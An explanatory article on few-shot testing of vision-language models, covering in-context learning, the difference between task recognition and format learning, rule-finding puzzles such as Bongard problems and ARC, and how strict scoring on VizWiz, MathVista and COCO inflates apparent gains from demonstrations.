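# Few-shot tests of vision-language models: what they measure that zero-shot prompts do not

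## What few-shot testing of a vision-language model involves

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text, or in some cases images. People use these models to describe photographs, answer questions about charts and read signs. A few-shot test measures how well a model does a task after seeing a handful of solved examples. The tester puts the examples into the prompt (the model's input), adds a new case without its answer, and checks the reply. Each solved example is called a demonstration, or shot, and the new case is called the query. A zero-shot test has no demonstrations. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, don't change during the test, so the examples affect the model's replies only while they are in the prompt. Researchers call this way of learning from the prompt in-context learning.

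Most recent vision-language models join a large language model to a visual encoder, according to *MMICL* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2023). The encoder turns a picture into a series of vectors, which the language model can process alongside words. If a model accepts several pictures with text in between, a tester can show it several solved examples in a row. Some well-known early models, including BLIP-2 and LLaVA, supported only one image per prompt, so they could not be given illustrated examples. Pictures also use many tokens, the units in which a language model handles its input. LLaVA uses 576 tokens for a single image, according to *VL-ICL Bench* (Zong, Bohdal and Hospedales, 2024), a set of tests for in-context learning with images. At that rate, eight demonstrations and a query overflow a window of 4,000 tokens.

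### One prompt from start to finish

*VL-ICL Bench* includes a test called operator induction. Each image shows two single digits with a question mark in place of the plus, minus or times sign between them. The table below shows an example prompt in the order the model receives it. The instruction, the first demonstration and the query follow the benchmark; the other two sums and the wording of the question are illustrative.

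| Part of the prompt | Image | Text | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | none | "Induce the mathematical operator and calculate the result." | none |
| Demonstration 1 | 1 ? 3 | What is the result? | 4 |
| Demonstration 2 | 5 ? 2 | What is the result? | 7 |
| Demonstration 3 | 4 ? 4 | What is the result? | 8 |
| Query | 2 ? 7 | What is the result? | for the model to supply |

The right answer is 9, because the question mark stands for addition in every demonstration. On its own, the "2 ? 7" in the query image could also mean multiplication, which gives 14, or subtraction, which gives −5. The first demonstration rules these out, since only addition turns 1 and 3 into 4. If the tester had used 2 ? 2 = 4 instead, which fits both addition and multiplication, we would learn nothing about the model from a wrong answer. Even with good demonstrations, a model can answer incorrectly because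 it misreads a digit, infers the wrong operator or makes an arithmetic mistake.

A score comes from many such prompts. Zong and colleagues split each dataset in two, draw the demonstrations from one part and the queries from the other, and average the accuracy over three random seeds. They repeat this with different numbers of demonstrations to get a curve of accuracy against the number of shots.

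### The two quantities

Zong and colleagues write the zero-shot case as

$$p_\theta(y^* \mid x^*, I)$$

and the few-shot case as

$$p_\theta(y^* \mid x^*, I, S).$$

$x^*$ is the query, which in the example is the image "2 ? 7" and its question, and $y^*$ is an answer to it, such as "9". $I$ is the instruction. $S$ is the collection of demonstrations, $\{(x_1, y_1), \ldots, (x_k, y_k)\}$, where each $x_i$ is an input, each $y_i$ is its answer and $k$ is the number of shots. The vertical bar means "given", so the expression is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ assigns to $y^*$ given the prompt.

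The same $\theta$ appears in both lines because few-shot testing leaves the weights unchanged, whereas fine-tuning uses examples to change them. If the query and the instruction also stay the same, any change in the probability comes from $S$. Because $S$ is a set, the notation omits the order of the demonstrations in the prompt. Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022), in *Flamingo*, shuffled their demonstrations at random unless they had a reason not to.

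Two methods are common for turning a model's probabilities into an answer, and Alayrac and colleagues used both. In an open-ended test, the model generates text freely and the tester compares it with the correct answer. In a close-ended test, the tester lists the possible answers and takes the one to which the model gives the highest probability. Seeing how other answers are worded helps less in a close-ended test, because the model can't lose points for odd wording.

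### Instructions and examples are separate choices

Zong and colleagues describe $I$ as optional. The word "zero-shot" therefore only tells us that $S$ is missing, and a tester still has to decide whether to include an instruction. This gives four possible prompts:

| | No demonstrations | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| **No instruction** | $p_\theta(y^* \mid x^*)$: the image "2 ? 7" and its question, nothing else | $p_\theta(y^* \mid x^*, S)$: three solved sums, then the query |
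| **Instruction** | $p_\theta(y^* \mid x^*, I)$: a sentence about the task, then the query | $p_\theta(y^* \mid x^*, I, S)$: the sentence, three solved sums, then the query |

Moving along a row shows what the demonstrations add, and moving down a column shows what the instruction adds. Comparing the bottom left with the top right changes both at once, which is easy to do by accident. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) defined zero-shot as an instruction with no demonstrations, but their few-shot runs included a written description for only some of the tasks. They ran one simple exercise, removing stray symbols from a word, both with and without a description. Accuracy went up with the description and with more examples.

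The instruction can matter a great deal even when the demonstrations are already there. Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models*, gave a model invented names for two kinds of object, with one picture of each, and asked it to name a further picture. The model got 29.0% right. With explanatory text at the front of the prompt, it got 53.4%. Since picking one of the two names at random would score 50%, the first figure suggests that the model often wrote something that was neither name. The text seems to have fixed that problem without doing much to help the model tell the two objects apart. (Confusingly, Tsimpoukelli and colleagues call this explanatory text "task induction". The term more naturally means working out from the demonstrations which task to do, and that is its sense in the rest of the discussion.)

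Instructions also differ in how much they reveal about the task. The instruction in the operator prompt states that there is an operator to find, but only the demonstrations show which one. Another test in *VL-ICL Bench* uses photographs in which a red box surrounds some text, and its short instruction is to answer with the text inside the box. Because that instruction gives the entire rule, a model that can read and follow instructions doesn't need demonstrations to discover the task, although they might still help it in some other way.

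### What demonstrations can supply

In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) distinguish two ways a model can use demonstrations. Their experiments involve only text, but the distinction also applies to images.

Task recognition means using the demonstrations to identify a task that the model can already do. In one test from *VL-ICL Bench*, each image shows a scene full of simple objects, the text beside it names an attribute, such as "color: red", and the answer is the number of objects that match. Many models could count red objects if asked, but the prompt doesn't tell them to count, so they have to infer the task from the demonstrations.

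Pan and colleagues also give a formal version. If a model relies on recognition alone, then

$$p_\theta(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{x_i, y_i\}) = p_\theta(y \mid x_{\text{test}}, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\}),$$

where $x_{\text{test}}$ is the query. On the left the model has the demonstrations as pairs. On the right it has the same inputs and the same answers, but no information about which answer belongs to which input. The equation says that this makes no difference to the prediction, and so random labels (the basis of their experiments) should do little harm. The counting test fits well enough: a run of small whole numbers next to pictures of objects hints at counting even if the numbers are on the wrong pictures.

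In task learning, the model uses the demonstrations to learn a link between inputs and answers that training did not supply. Invented names are the standard visual example. A prompt shows a picture of one animal with the caption "this is a dax" and a picture of another with "this is a blicket", followed by a new picture to name. Earlier training could not tell the model which animal is the dax, so it has to rely on the captions. It may still learn fairly little, because, as Tsimpoukelli and colleagues acknowledge about their invented words, the model may well already know the categories under other names.

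Task recognition and task learning are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. The operator test depends on pairing each question with its answer, because "1 ? 3" indicates addition only if the answer is 4. By the formal definition, this cannot be pure recognition. But the model already knows addition, so the test is recognition in the plain sense of identifying a familiar task. Pan and colleagues concede something similar about their own results, where a model that seems to learn a new mapping may be matching the pattern to concepts from its training. They say this could count as an advanced form of task recognition. The plain sense is more useful for judging a test, since a tester usually wants to know whether the model could already do the task.

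A model's score may also rise through format learning, which means picking up how answers should be worded without getting any better at the problem. Zong and colleagues give an example from VizWiz, a collection of questions that blind people asked about photographs. The dataset marks questions that have no answer as "unanswerable". A model that replies "I don't know" is right in substance but scores nothing, because the scoring program looks for matching text. After a few demonstrations, it may switch to the expected word and score higher.

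A single set of demonstrations can have more than one of these effects. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues showed their model a picture of an aeroplane and had it complete a sentence about who invented it. The model answered "an aerospace engineer". It had learned about images from captions in which general words replaced people's names, so it avoided names when a picture was present. When the researchers put two demonstrations before the prompt, one crediting Zacharias Janssen with the microscope and the other crediting Henry Ford with the Model T, the model named the Wright brothers, though sometimes only after three or four tries. The demonstrations didn't supply this fact, which the model had learned in its earlier training on text. Their effect could be called format learning or task recognition.

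### From GPT-3 to Flamingo

Few-shot prompting became well known with GPT-3, a text-only model with 175 billion parameters that OpenAI described in 2020. Brown and colleagues typically gave it between 10 and 100 demonstrations, as many as its context window could hold. Their best-known illustration asks for a translation from English to French, lists a few pairs such as "sea otter" and "loutre de mer", and ends with "cheese". They noted that GPT-3 must have learned to translate during training, not from the pairs in the prompt, while unscrambling words or using a made-up word looked more like learning from the prompt. They left open where most tasks fall between these two cases. A later survey of prompting methods, *The Prompt Report* (2024), also cautions that in-context learning, as Brown and colleagues use the term, need not involve learning a new task.

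Examples were already used to convey the answer format in tests of text-only language models. LAMBADA requires a model to supply the last word of a passage, but the ordinary layout doesn't indicate that the answer should be a single word. Brown and colleagues rewrote the passages as fill-in-the-blank exercises and placed solved ones before the test passage. GPT-3 scored 86.4%, against 76.2% with no examples and the ordinary layout. With one example it scored 72.5%, lower than with none. They guessed that a model needs several examples to recognize the pattern.

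The following year, Tsimpoukelli and colleagues at DeepMind applied the method to images. They took a language model with 7 billion parameters, kept its weights fixed, and trained only a visual encoder, on about three million captioned pictures. To test it, they built the dax and blicket task from ImageNet photographs. They picked two categories at random, assigned the two names at random, showed captioned pictures from each category in alternation, and finished with a new picture and the words "this is a". A model that always answers "dax" gets half of these right. With the explanatory text included, accuracy rose from 53.4% with one picture per category to 58.9% with five. When the researchers withheld the images, it stayed between 45% and 49%. With five categories instead of two, the model was not significantly above chance. These results were weak, but later researchers kept using the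 design. In the 2024 tests by Zong and colleagues, the best model reached 98.7% on the two-category version.

The same 2021 paper also reports results on ordinary question answering about pictures. The model's accuracy rose from 29.5% with no examples to 38.2% with four. The accuracy of a blind version, trained with every image blacked out, rose from 26.2% to 33.3%, so most of the gain was possible without seeing the pictures.

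Flamingo, also from DeepMind, followed in 2022 with up to 80 billion parameters. Alayrac and colleagues trained it partly on about 43 million web pages that interleaved text and images, as a few-shot prompt does. They tested it on 16 benchmarks, mostly question answering and captioning, with 4 and 32 demonstrations and with a "zero-shot" prompt that in most cases still included two example texts without their images. On VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs, the largest model's score rose from 56.3% with zero shots to 67.6% with 32. On COCO, a captioning benchmark, its score rose from 84.3 to 113.8 on a scale that measures similarity to human-written captions. With 32 examples, it beat the best fine-tuned systems on six of the benchmarks.

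Question answering and captioning became the usual way to measure in-context learning in vision-language models. Zong and colleagues suspect that this was largely because the datasets and scoring programs already existed. Flamingo's scores rose when it was given examples, but it could already answer questions and describe pictures without them, so the increase alone does not show what the examples supplied.

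## Why a test shows examples instead of stating the task

A test can avoid the ambiguity in Flamingo's scores by leaving the rule out of the prompt, so that the model has to infer the rule from the demonstrations.

Tests show examples instead of stating the task mainly so that they also measure whether a model can work out the rule. Zong and colleagues deliberately left the rule out of their counting test. They remark that a model could do the task without examples if the question were detailed enough, and they say much the same about their task of reading boxed text. But they wanted to know whether a model could learn these tasks from examples.

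Some things are also easier to show than to describe. Xue, Lu and colleagues (2026), whose *TwinICL* benchmark presents the same puzzles as text and as pictures, point out that demonstrations spare the user from describing every relevant object, relation or transformation. A factory inspector, for example, may recognize a bad weld at a glance but struggle to write down what makes it bad.

Invented names such as "dax" are a special case because they have no meaning until the prompt supplies one. For the same reason, psychologists have long used such words to study how children learn names.

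A more practical argument, though probably the weakest, is that users often have a folder of solved cases and no written rule. Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, observe that real prompts mostly describe tasks and seldom demonstrate them. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Mimicking or Reasoning*, note that it is often unrealistic to expect closely relevant examples with correct answers for a new question. Some users do have such examples, like an inspector with a box of rejected parts, but a tester who relies on this argument should say who the users are.

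### Bongard problems and ARC

In 1967 the Soviet computer scientist Mikhail Bongard published a book on pattern recognition that included a hundred puzzles with hidden rules. Each puzzle, now called a Bongard problem, has six simple drawings on the left and six on the right. The solver has to find a property that all the drawings on the left have and none on the right do. In an easy one, the left side has triangles and the right side has quadrilaterals. Nobody tells the solver whether to look at shape, size, number or position, and much of the difficulty is in choosing which. The drawings on the right are necessary because six triangles alone would also fit the rule "figures with straight sides".

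François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, used a similar idea in 2019 for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids in which the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver then gets a new first grid and has to produce the second. Chollet argued that a high score on a known task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can reach it with enough training data or by building in the solution. He wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns an unfamiliar task, so the puzzles use many different rules and are meant to require only basic knowledge, such as counting and the idea of an object.

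Bongard's solver has to state the rule, whereas Chollet's has to apply it to a new case. Few-shot tests of vision-language models usually follow Chollet, which makes scoring easier, but a right answer doesn't show that the model could say what the task was. In *Beyond Prediction*, Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) gave four text-only language models 100 or 200 labeled examples of an artificial rule, then asked them both to state the rule and to answer new cases. The models' direct answers were 67% to 83% correct. When the researchers applied the models' stated rules to the same cases, only 50% to 63% of the answers were correct, and guessing would give 50%. The models may have had a rule that they couldn't put into words, or they may never have had the whole rule.

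### Three kinds of task

Huang and colleagues sort few-shot tasks by whether the problem is well defined without demonstrations. Visual question answering is well defined because a question like "What is this surf trick called?" is clear even if a model can't answer it. They put captioning in the same class because the request is clear, even though many captions could be right for one picture. Problems in their other class, such as finding an unknown operator or naming an object from an invented category, make no sense until the prompt includes solved cases.

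Some tasks in that second class need only a sentence of instruction, while others depend on information specific to the examples.

| Kind of task | Example | What could specify it without demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Clear from the query | Naming a surf trick | The question already does |
| One sentence would do | Counting red objects, reading boxed text, finding an operator | "Count the objects with this attribute" |
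| The information lies in the examples | Deciding which animal is a "dax" | A description of what this prompt's pictures show |

Any category in the last row that has an ordinary name can move up a row. For example, a prompt could say "a dax is a lion and a blicket is a violin", and the model would then need no pictures to know what the words mean.

The tests also differ in what the writer of the instruction has to know. "Count the objects with this attribute" works for every prompt in the counting test, and someone could write it without seeing any of the images. In the operator test, the writer has to choose one of three sentences for each prompt. For the dax, the writer has to look at the pictures in each prompt, recognize what they show and put it into words. Because the link between the word and the animal is arbitrary, the prompt has to supply it, though not necessarily as a picture.

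If the category has no ordinary name, the description gets longer and may still leave cases open. "A lumpy blue figure with two short arms" rules out most objects, but it doesn't settle whether a figure with one long arm counts. Whether a task can be stated in words is therefore partly a matter of degree, and depends on how much a description of reasonable length would leave undecided. If the dax is a lion, the score shows whether a model can attach a new label to a category it probably already knows. Using a family of shapes that nobody has named would come closer to testing whether the model can learn the category itself.

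### Instructions and examples as evidence about a hidden task

There is a theoretical reason to doubt that showing a task and stating it are so different. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the fact that sentences in the same document tend to belong together. To predict the next word of a biography, a model benefits from working out that it is reading a biography. Xie and colleagues call this hidden property of a document its concept, and they suggest that a model treats a few-shot prompt in the same way. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", the likely continuation of "Marie Curie was" is "Polish", because the examples point to a concept that links people to nationalities. In symbols,

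$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt})\; p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt})\; d(\text{concept}).$$

The model's prediction is an average of what each concept would predict, weighted by how probable the concept is given the prompt. As examples accumulate, the weight should shift to the right concept. Xie and colleagues prove, for a simplified kind of artificial text, that the prediction then becomes as good as possible. Their main condition is that the examples distinguish the right concept from the others strongly enough to outweigh the noise from placing unrelated examples side by side.

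The mathematics covers only examples. A companion blog post from the Stanford AI Lab suggests how to add instructions, by treating a task description as a direct observation of the hidden concept. Write $t$ for a possible task, $I$ for the instruction and $S$ for the demonstrations. If the instruction and the demonstrations are separate pieces of evidence about the task, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(t \mid I, S) \propto p(t)\; p(I \mid t)\; p(S \mid t).$$

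Suppose a model has to infer which operator a question mark stands for, and starts with a probability of 0.5 for plus, 0.2 for minus and 0.3 for times. The demonstration "1 ? 3 = 4" rules out minus and times, so the probability of plus rises to 1. The sentence "the question mark means plus" has the same effect. The demonstration "2 ? 2 = 4" rules out only minus, which leaves plus at 0.625 (0.5/0.8) and times at 0.375. If the model then answers "9" to "2 ? 7", it may get credit for a preference for plus that it had from the start.

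On this account, once a sentence and a set of demonstrations have led to the same beliefs about the task, the model does the same thing with those beliefs, so examples don't require a special kind of learning. But a real model may be better at using one kind of evidence than the other. It has to understand some words to use the sentence, whereas using the demonstrations involves reading several pictures, relating each to its answer and finding what they have in common. A few-shot test with a hidden rule measures whether the model can work out the rule from the demonstrations, together with the abilities it needs to then carry out the task.

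Nguyen and colleagues define the value of a description as the number of extra demonstrations that would reduce the error by the same amount. In their model, a task is a list of $d$ unknown numbers, and a description gives an estimate of each with precision $c$ (one divided by the variance). If little else is known and the description is certainly about the right task, it is worth about $c + d + 1$ demonstrations before the solver has seen any. With five unknowns and a precision of 100, its value is about 106. If there is a 10% chance that the description belongs to a different task, its value falls to 4.7, and greater precision barely helps. After 100 demonstrations, the value rises back to 83.5 because the demonstrations give evidence of whether the description applies.

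They also gave language models a simple version of the problem, in which a model had to predict the next number in a list, given a sentence describing where the numbers came from. To an ideal reasoner, the most precise description would have been worth about 35 demonstrations. When models answered without writing out their reasoning, it was worth less than a third of that to every model. With reasoning switched on, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal. These were text-only tasks with artificial numbers, but they show that the same information can be worth different amounts to a model depending on how it is presented and whether the model reasons before answering.

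The Bayesian account may also be wrong about how models work. *AutoElicit* (2024), a paper on using language models to supply expert knowledge for statistics, cites evidence that these models violate the martingale property. Roughly, this property requires that a model's forecast not drift on average as the model generates further examples by sampling from its own predictions. A Bayesian learner must satisfy it when the order of the examples carries no information.

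Tasks that training did not cover are another difficulty. Xie and colleagues trained small models on artificial text from five concepts, and in-context learning failed when the prompts came from other concepts. Yet in an experiment described in the Stanford post, GPT-3 learned an odd mapping from sports to animals and from vegetables to sports almost perfectly. The post suggests that a model might combine familiar operations in a new way. Learning what "dax" means could work the same way, since naming things is a familiar operation even when the name is new.

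### The objection that examples only locate a task

Reynolds and McDonell (2021) had reached a similar idea from practice in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*. They argued that GPT-3 often uses the examples in its prompt to identify which of its existing abilities to apply, rather than to learn how to do the task, and that a well-written prompt could serve the same purpose without examples.

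Reynolds and McDonell's evidence is a test of French-to-English translation, scored by BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation. The larger of their two models scored 27.9 with ten examples in the layout that OpenAI had used. It scored 33.3 with no examples and the bare prompt "French: [phrase] English:". Adding one example to the bare prompt lowered the score to 27.6. Reynolds and McDonell found that the model was treating the example as part of a continuing story. With ten examples, the score was 33.4, almost the same as with none.

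Reynolds and McDonell's argument is more general than their result. On the smaller model, the bare prompt scored 23.5, below the 25.1 for ten examples, although a more elaborate prompt about a "masterful French translator" reached 26.5. OpenAI had reported 38.3 with 64 examples for the larger model, and they could not repeat that run. Translation also suits their case unusually well, because ten sentences are too few to learn French from. They acknowledge that examples are the best way to communicate some tasks, such as those that need an unusual answer format or are hard to describe in words.

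Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling In-Context Learning*, found support for part of the objection in text-only models with up to 40 billion parameters. On tasks that the models could recognize, a single example did much better than an instruction alone and further examples added little, roughly as expected if examples mainly help a model locate a task. On tasks that the models could not recognize, they copied the label of whichever example most resembled the query. If no example resembled it, they tended to repeat the first label in the prompt. Examples can therefore raise a score without helping a model locate the task, although copying labels is not the kind of learning that testers hope to find.

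The objection is strong against claims that a model *learned to translate* or *learned to count* from a few demonstrations. It is weaker against a test of whether the model can find the rule, because that test is meant to measure the ability to locate the right task. It also doesn't fit made-up names very well, since training can't supply their meaning. For the tasks in the middle row of the table, the sensible response is to rerun the test with the rule stated and compare the scores.

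### Checking that the examples determine the task

A test of rule-finding is fair only if the examples contain enough information to find the rule. If there are only a few possible rules, a test designer can easily check this by applying each rule to every example and crossing out those that give a wrong answer.

| Demonstration | Plus | Minus | Times | Operators left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ? 3 = 4 | 4 | −2 | 3 | plus |
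| 2 ? 2 = 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | plus, times |
| 5 ? 0 = 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | plus, minus |

With digits from 1 to 9, "2 ? 2 = 4" is the only ambiguous demonstration. Addition and multiplication give the same result when $a + b = ab$, or equivalently $(a-1)(b-1) = 1$, and the only positive whole numbers that satisfy this are $a = b = 2$. A randomly chosen addition example therefore has a 1 in 81 chance of being ambiguous. If the digits include zero, the chance rises to 11 in 100, because adding zero and subtracting zero give the same result.

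Liu and colleagues did this by computer for a much longer list. Their inputs had seven or eight attributes, each low, medium or high, and a hidden rule used some of them to give one of two answers. They also proved a general bound for rules with two possible answers. Suppose there are $N$ distinct candidate rules and $n$ randomly drawn examples, half with each answer. Let $\delta_{\min}$ be the disagreement rate between the true rule and its closest rival, averaged over the two answers. Then

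$$\Pr(\text{some rival survives}) \le (N-1)(1-\delta_{\min})^n.$$

More examples quickly rule out the rivals if every rival often disagrees with the true rule, but it takes many more if one of them nearly always agrees with it. In practice, when the rule required three conditions at once, a median of 1,013 rivals remained after five examples and 24 after twelve. When it required at least three of four conditions, the median after five was 41,537. With 100 examples, 47 of the 48 sets left only the true rule, and with 200 all of them did. A five-shot test built from such rules would penalize models for not finding a rule that the prompt gave too little information to identify.

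Which examples the tester draws can matter more than how complicated the rule is. When Liu and colleagues drew many sets of examples for each rule, at least 72% of the variation in the number of examples needed came from which examples were drawn. The mix of positive and negative examples also matters. Most alternative rules were first ruled out by positive examples when the correct rule required all its conditions to hold, but more than 99% were first ruled out by negative examples when any one condition was enough. A tester who shows only positive examples of an "any one of these" rule therefore fails to rule out most of the alternatives.

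Answering a single query can take less information than identifying the rule, because the rules that still fit the examples may all give the same answer. For 82.4% of the queries, the remaining rules agreed on the answer before the examples had ruled out all but one. It is useful to check whether the examples determine the answer and whether they determine the rule. If the remaining rules disagree about the query, as plus and times do about "2 ? 7" after "2 ? 2 = 4", the item has no single right answer and should come out of the test. If they agree, the item is fair, but a correct answer doesn't show which of those rules the model used.

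The check also depends on which rules are on the list. Of the three operators, only plus fits "1 ? 3 = 4", but "always answer 4" and "add one to the second digit" fit too. An instruction that mentions an operator rules these out, and so does a second demonstration such as "5 ? 2 = 7". Xue and colleagues prevent some ambiguities when they generate their puzzles. If the hidden rule is to pick the second of five shapes, all five are different, because two hearts at the start would leave it unclear whether the answer came from the first or second position. If the rule is to merge identical neighbors, every input contains at least one such pair, because otherwise the answer would match the input and the rule would look like copying.

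When the examples are photographs, a tester can't list everything a label could mean. Suppose a prompt labels one photograph of a dog on a lawn with the made-up word "dax" and one of a cat on a sofa with "blicket". "Dax" could mean a dog or anything outdoors, so a picture of a dog on a sofa has no certain answer. The tester can reduce this ambiguity by showing several photographs of each category with different backgrounds. Giving the same prompts to people also helps, because if they disagree about the answer, the examples are probably ambiguous.

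## Why question answering and captioning reveal little learning from examples

In question answering and captioning, models don't need examples to know what to do, but examples often raise their scores. Much of the increase seems to come from learning the expected output format, which matters when the scoring program is strict.

### What four solved questions can teach

Suppose a blind person photographs a tin of pears and asks what is in it. The picture is slightly blurred, and the model answers "peas". Now suppose the prompt starts with four solved questions about other photographs: the color of a shirt, the setting of a thermostat, the value of a banknote, and the contents of a box in a room too dark to see anything. None of them is relevant to the tin. Most vision-language models also encode each picture separately, so the vectors for the tin are the same with four demonstrations as with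 none. If those vectors lack the detail needed to tell "pears" from "peas", the demonstrations can't restore it.

A few examples are also unlikely to supply knowledge the model lacks. If it never learned the name of a surf trick, four example questions about buses won't teach it. Zong and colleagues argue that the main obstacles in question answering and captioning generally are fine visual detail and common-sense knowledge, which a few examples can't reasonably teach.

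A model can still learn from the dark room example to write "unanswerable", the exact word that VizWiz's scoring program requires. The other three answers show that replies should be a word or two long, with no introductory sentence. Models also tend to write longer captions than the human ones in COCO, and examples show them how brief to be.

It takes an experiment to find out how much of a gain is format learning, because demonstrations may also help in other ways. They might direct a model to the relevant part of a picture, for instance if every answer comes from a label. If the tester picks demonstrations that resemble the query, one of them may contain the answer.

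### Scoring for wording and for meaning

Zong and colleagues scored seven models from 2023 and 2024 with the usual strict metrics, then again with ones that tolerate differences in wording. For the tolerant score on MathVista, which asks mathematical questions about charts, diagrams and other pictures, a language model extracted the answer from each reply. On VizWiz, a language model judged whether the reply meant the same as the reference answer. For COCO, the strict metric was CIDEr, which measures overlap with human-written captions, and the tolerant one was a model's rating from 1 to 10. The table gives each score with zero and eight demonstrations.

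| Model | MathVista, string match | MathVista, extracted answer | VizWiz, exact match | VizWiz, model judge | COCO, CIDEr | COCO, rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo-9B | 9.0 → 22.0 | 21.0 → 23.5 | 24.6 → 35.1 | 31.5 → 37.3 | 78.2 → 93.3 | 2.7 → 2.9 |
| Otter | 14.0 → 19.5 | 20.0 → 19.5 | 20.1 → 25.7 | 23.4 → 24.9 | 86.2 → 100.5 | 5.6 → 5.6 |
| IDEFICS-9B | 0.5 → 21.0 | 22.5 → 23.5 | 33.2 → 41.9 | 35.1 → 41.4 | 71.6 → 98.5 | 6.2 → 6.2 |
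| InternLM-XComposer2 | 22.5 → 24.0 | 28.0 → 26.0 | 71.9 → 71.7 | 72.9 → 68.4 | 125.7 → 129.8 | 6.7 → 4.6 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 20.0 → 22.0 | 19.0 → 19.0 | 32.4 → 40.9 | 37.4 → 41.2 | 121.1 → 136.9 | 6.2 → 6.1 |
| LLaVA-Next-7B | 23.0 → 9.5 | 23.0 → 10.5 | 54.1 → 0.4 | 55.3 → 2.5 | 131.2 → 26.3 | 6.3 → 3.6 |
| Emu2-Chat | 18.5 → 20.0 | 24.5 → 22.0 | 31.1 → 42.7 | 35.7 → 42.0 | 126.3 → 133.5 | 6.2 → 6.2 |

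LLaVA-Next is a special case because it was trained on one image at a time and eight demonstrations overflow its context window. As a result, its scores collapse under either kind of scoring.

MathVista gives the clearest result. Under string matching, examples appear to raise IDEFICS-9B's accuracy from almost zero to about a fifth. When a language model extracts the answers, IDEFICS-9B scores 22.5% without examples, and eight demonstrations add one point. Excluding LLaVA-Next, examples raise the average score by 7.3 points under string matching but lower it by about a quarter of a point with extracted answers.

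A short calculation shows where the gain came from. Let $a$ be the share of replies that are right in substance, and $f$ the share of those that the strict program recognizes. If every reply that passes the strict test is also right in substance, the strict score is

$$s = a \times f.$$

For IDEFICS-9B, $f$ was 0.5/22.5, or about 2%, with no demonstrations and 21.0/23.5, or 89%, with eight. Meanwhile $a$ barely moved. For OpenFlamingo-9B, $f$ rose from 43% to 94% and $a$ from 21.0% to 23.5%. Nearly all of the improvement was in getting credit for answers the models could already give. (MathVista includes many multiple-choice questions, so some of those answers were probably guesses.)

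Zong and colleagues conclude on a conference poster that in-context learning on these benchmarks "primarily learns answer style/format". In their paper, they go further and say that replacing exact matching with a model judge almost completely removes the benefit of examples. That fits MathVista but overstates the VizWiz results. On VizWiz, examples still improve IDEFICS-9B's score by 6.3 points under the model judge, compared with 8.7 under exact matching. Across the six models other than LLaVA-Next, the average gain falls from 7.4 points to 3.2.

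One possible reason for this is that the judge was unreliable. With two demonstrations, IDEFICS-9B scored 45.3 by exact match but 40.7 by the judge, even though a reply that exactly matches the reference should also have the same meaning. Either the judge rejected some correct replies or the two scores used different reference answers.

Demonstrations may teach a model when to decline, as well as how to word it. If a model answers an unanswerable question with "a blue tin" zero-shot but "unanswerable" after demonstrations, a judge will mark the first reply wrong and the second right. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Introspection to Best Practices*, found that demonstrations greatly reduced invented answers to questions that couldn't be answered from the picture. But *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) describes "I don't know" as a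 shortcut that models can learn from demonstrations without using visual evidence. Suppose that 30 of 100 questions are unanswerable, and a model that always attempts an answer gets 21 right. It would get 30 right by replying "unanswerable" to everything. Even a judge that ignores differences in wording would count this as an improvement.

The caption results are harder to interpret. CIDEr rises for six of the seven models, by 27 points for IDEFICS-9B, while most ratings stay flat. The examples may have taught models to write in the style of COCO without describing pictures any better. But the rater was also told to consider completeness and creativity, and to reserve the top marks for detailed descriptions, so a model that learns to write short COCO captions may lose marks even if it makes fewer mistakes. InternLM-XComposer2's rating fell from 6.7 to 4.2 after one demonstration, while its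 CIDEr score hardly changed. It is also unclear which model did the rating. The rater is GPT-3.5 in the paper's main text but LLaVA-Next, one of the models tested, in the results table.

### The same models on text

A flat score might also mean that these models can't learn from examples at all. To check this, Zong and colleagues tested three of them on text-only tasks. On TREC, where the model sorts questions by type, eight demonstrations raised Qwen-VL-Chat from 43.6% to 72.6% and InternLM-XComposer2 from 59.0% to 82.8%. LLaVA-Next rose from 49.8% to 71.0%, though its scores collapsed on all three tests with pictures. On AGNews, where the model identifies the topic of a news story, LLaVA-Next rose from 74.7% to 85.4%, while InternLM-XComposer2 stayed at 84.0%.

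Zong and colleagues conclude that the language model inside a vision-language model keeps its ability to use examples. The comparison shows that the models can respond to demonstrations, but it doesn't show that they learned anything from the text examples beyond a set of labels. A model sorting questions by type has to know which types the dataset uses and what they are called, and the examples show both. The text results are reported as a single accuracy score, so we can't tell how much of the gain would disappear under more lenient scoring.

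### Demonstrations from a different dataset

Another way to test for format learning is to take the examples from a different dataset with the same kind of task. Huang and colleagues used two question-answering datasets, TextVQA, whose questions involve reading text in a photograph, and OK-VQA, whose questions require outside knowledge. They tested each with its own training examples as demonstrations, then with examples from the other. Some of the benefit should carry over if a model learned a better way to answer questions about pictures, but it should shrink or disappear if the model learned one dataset's conventions.

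The first tests scored OpenFlamingo and IDEFICS2 by exact match. OpenFlamingo's accuracy rose steadily with more demonstrations from the same dataset. With demonstrations from the other dataset, it usually rose very little or not at all. Some of its answers failed only because they were two words long when the dataset expected one. The prompt asked for "a single word or phrase" where necessary, but that evidently wasn't enough for this model.

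The results for IDEFICS2 are less consistent, and the effects are all small. On TextVQA, it scored 64.6% with no demonstrations, 67.5% with sixteen random ones from TextVQA, and 68.6% with sixteen from OK-VQA. Both datasets use short answers, so demonstrations from either could have led it to answer briefly. On OK-VQA, sixteen random demonstrations from the same dataset raised its score from 56.5% to 58.0%, while those from TextVQA made no difference.

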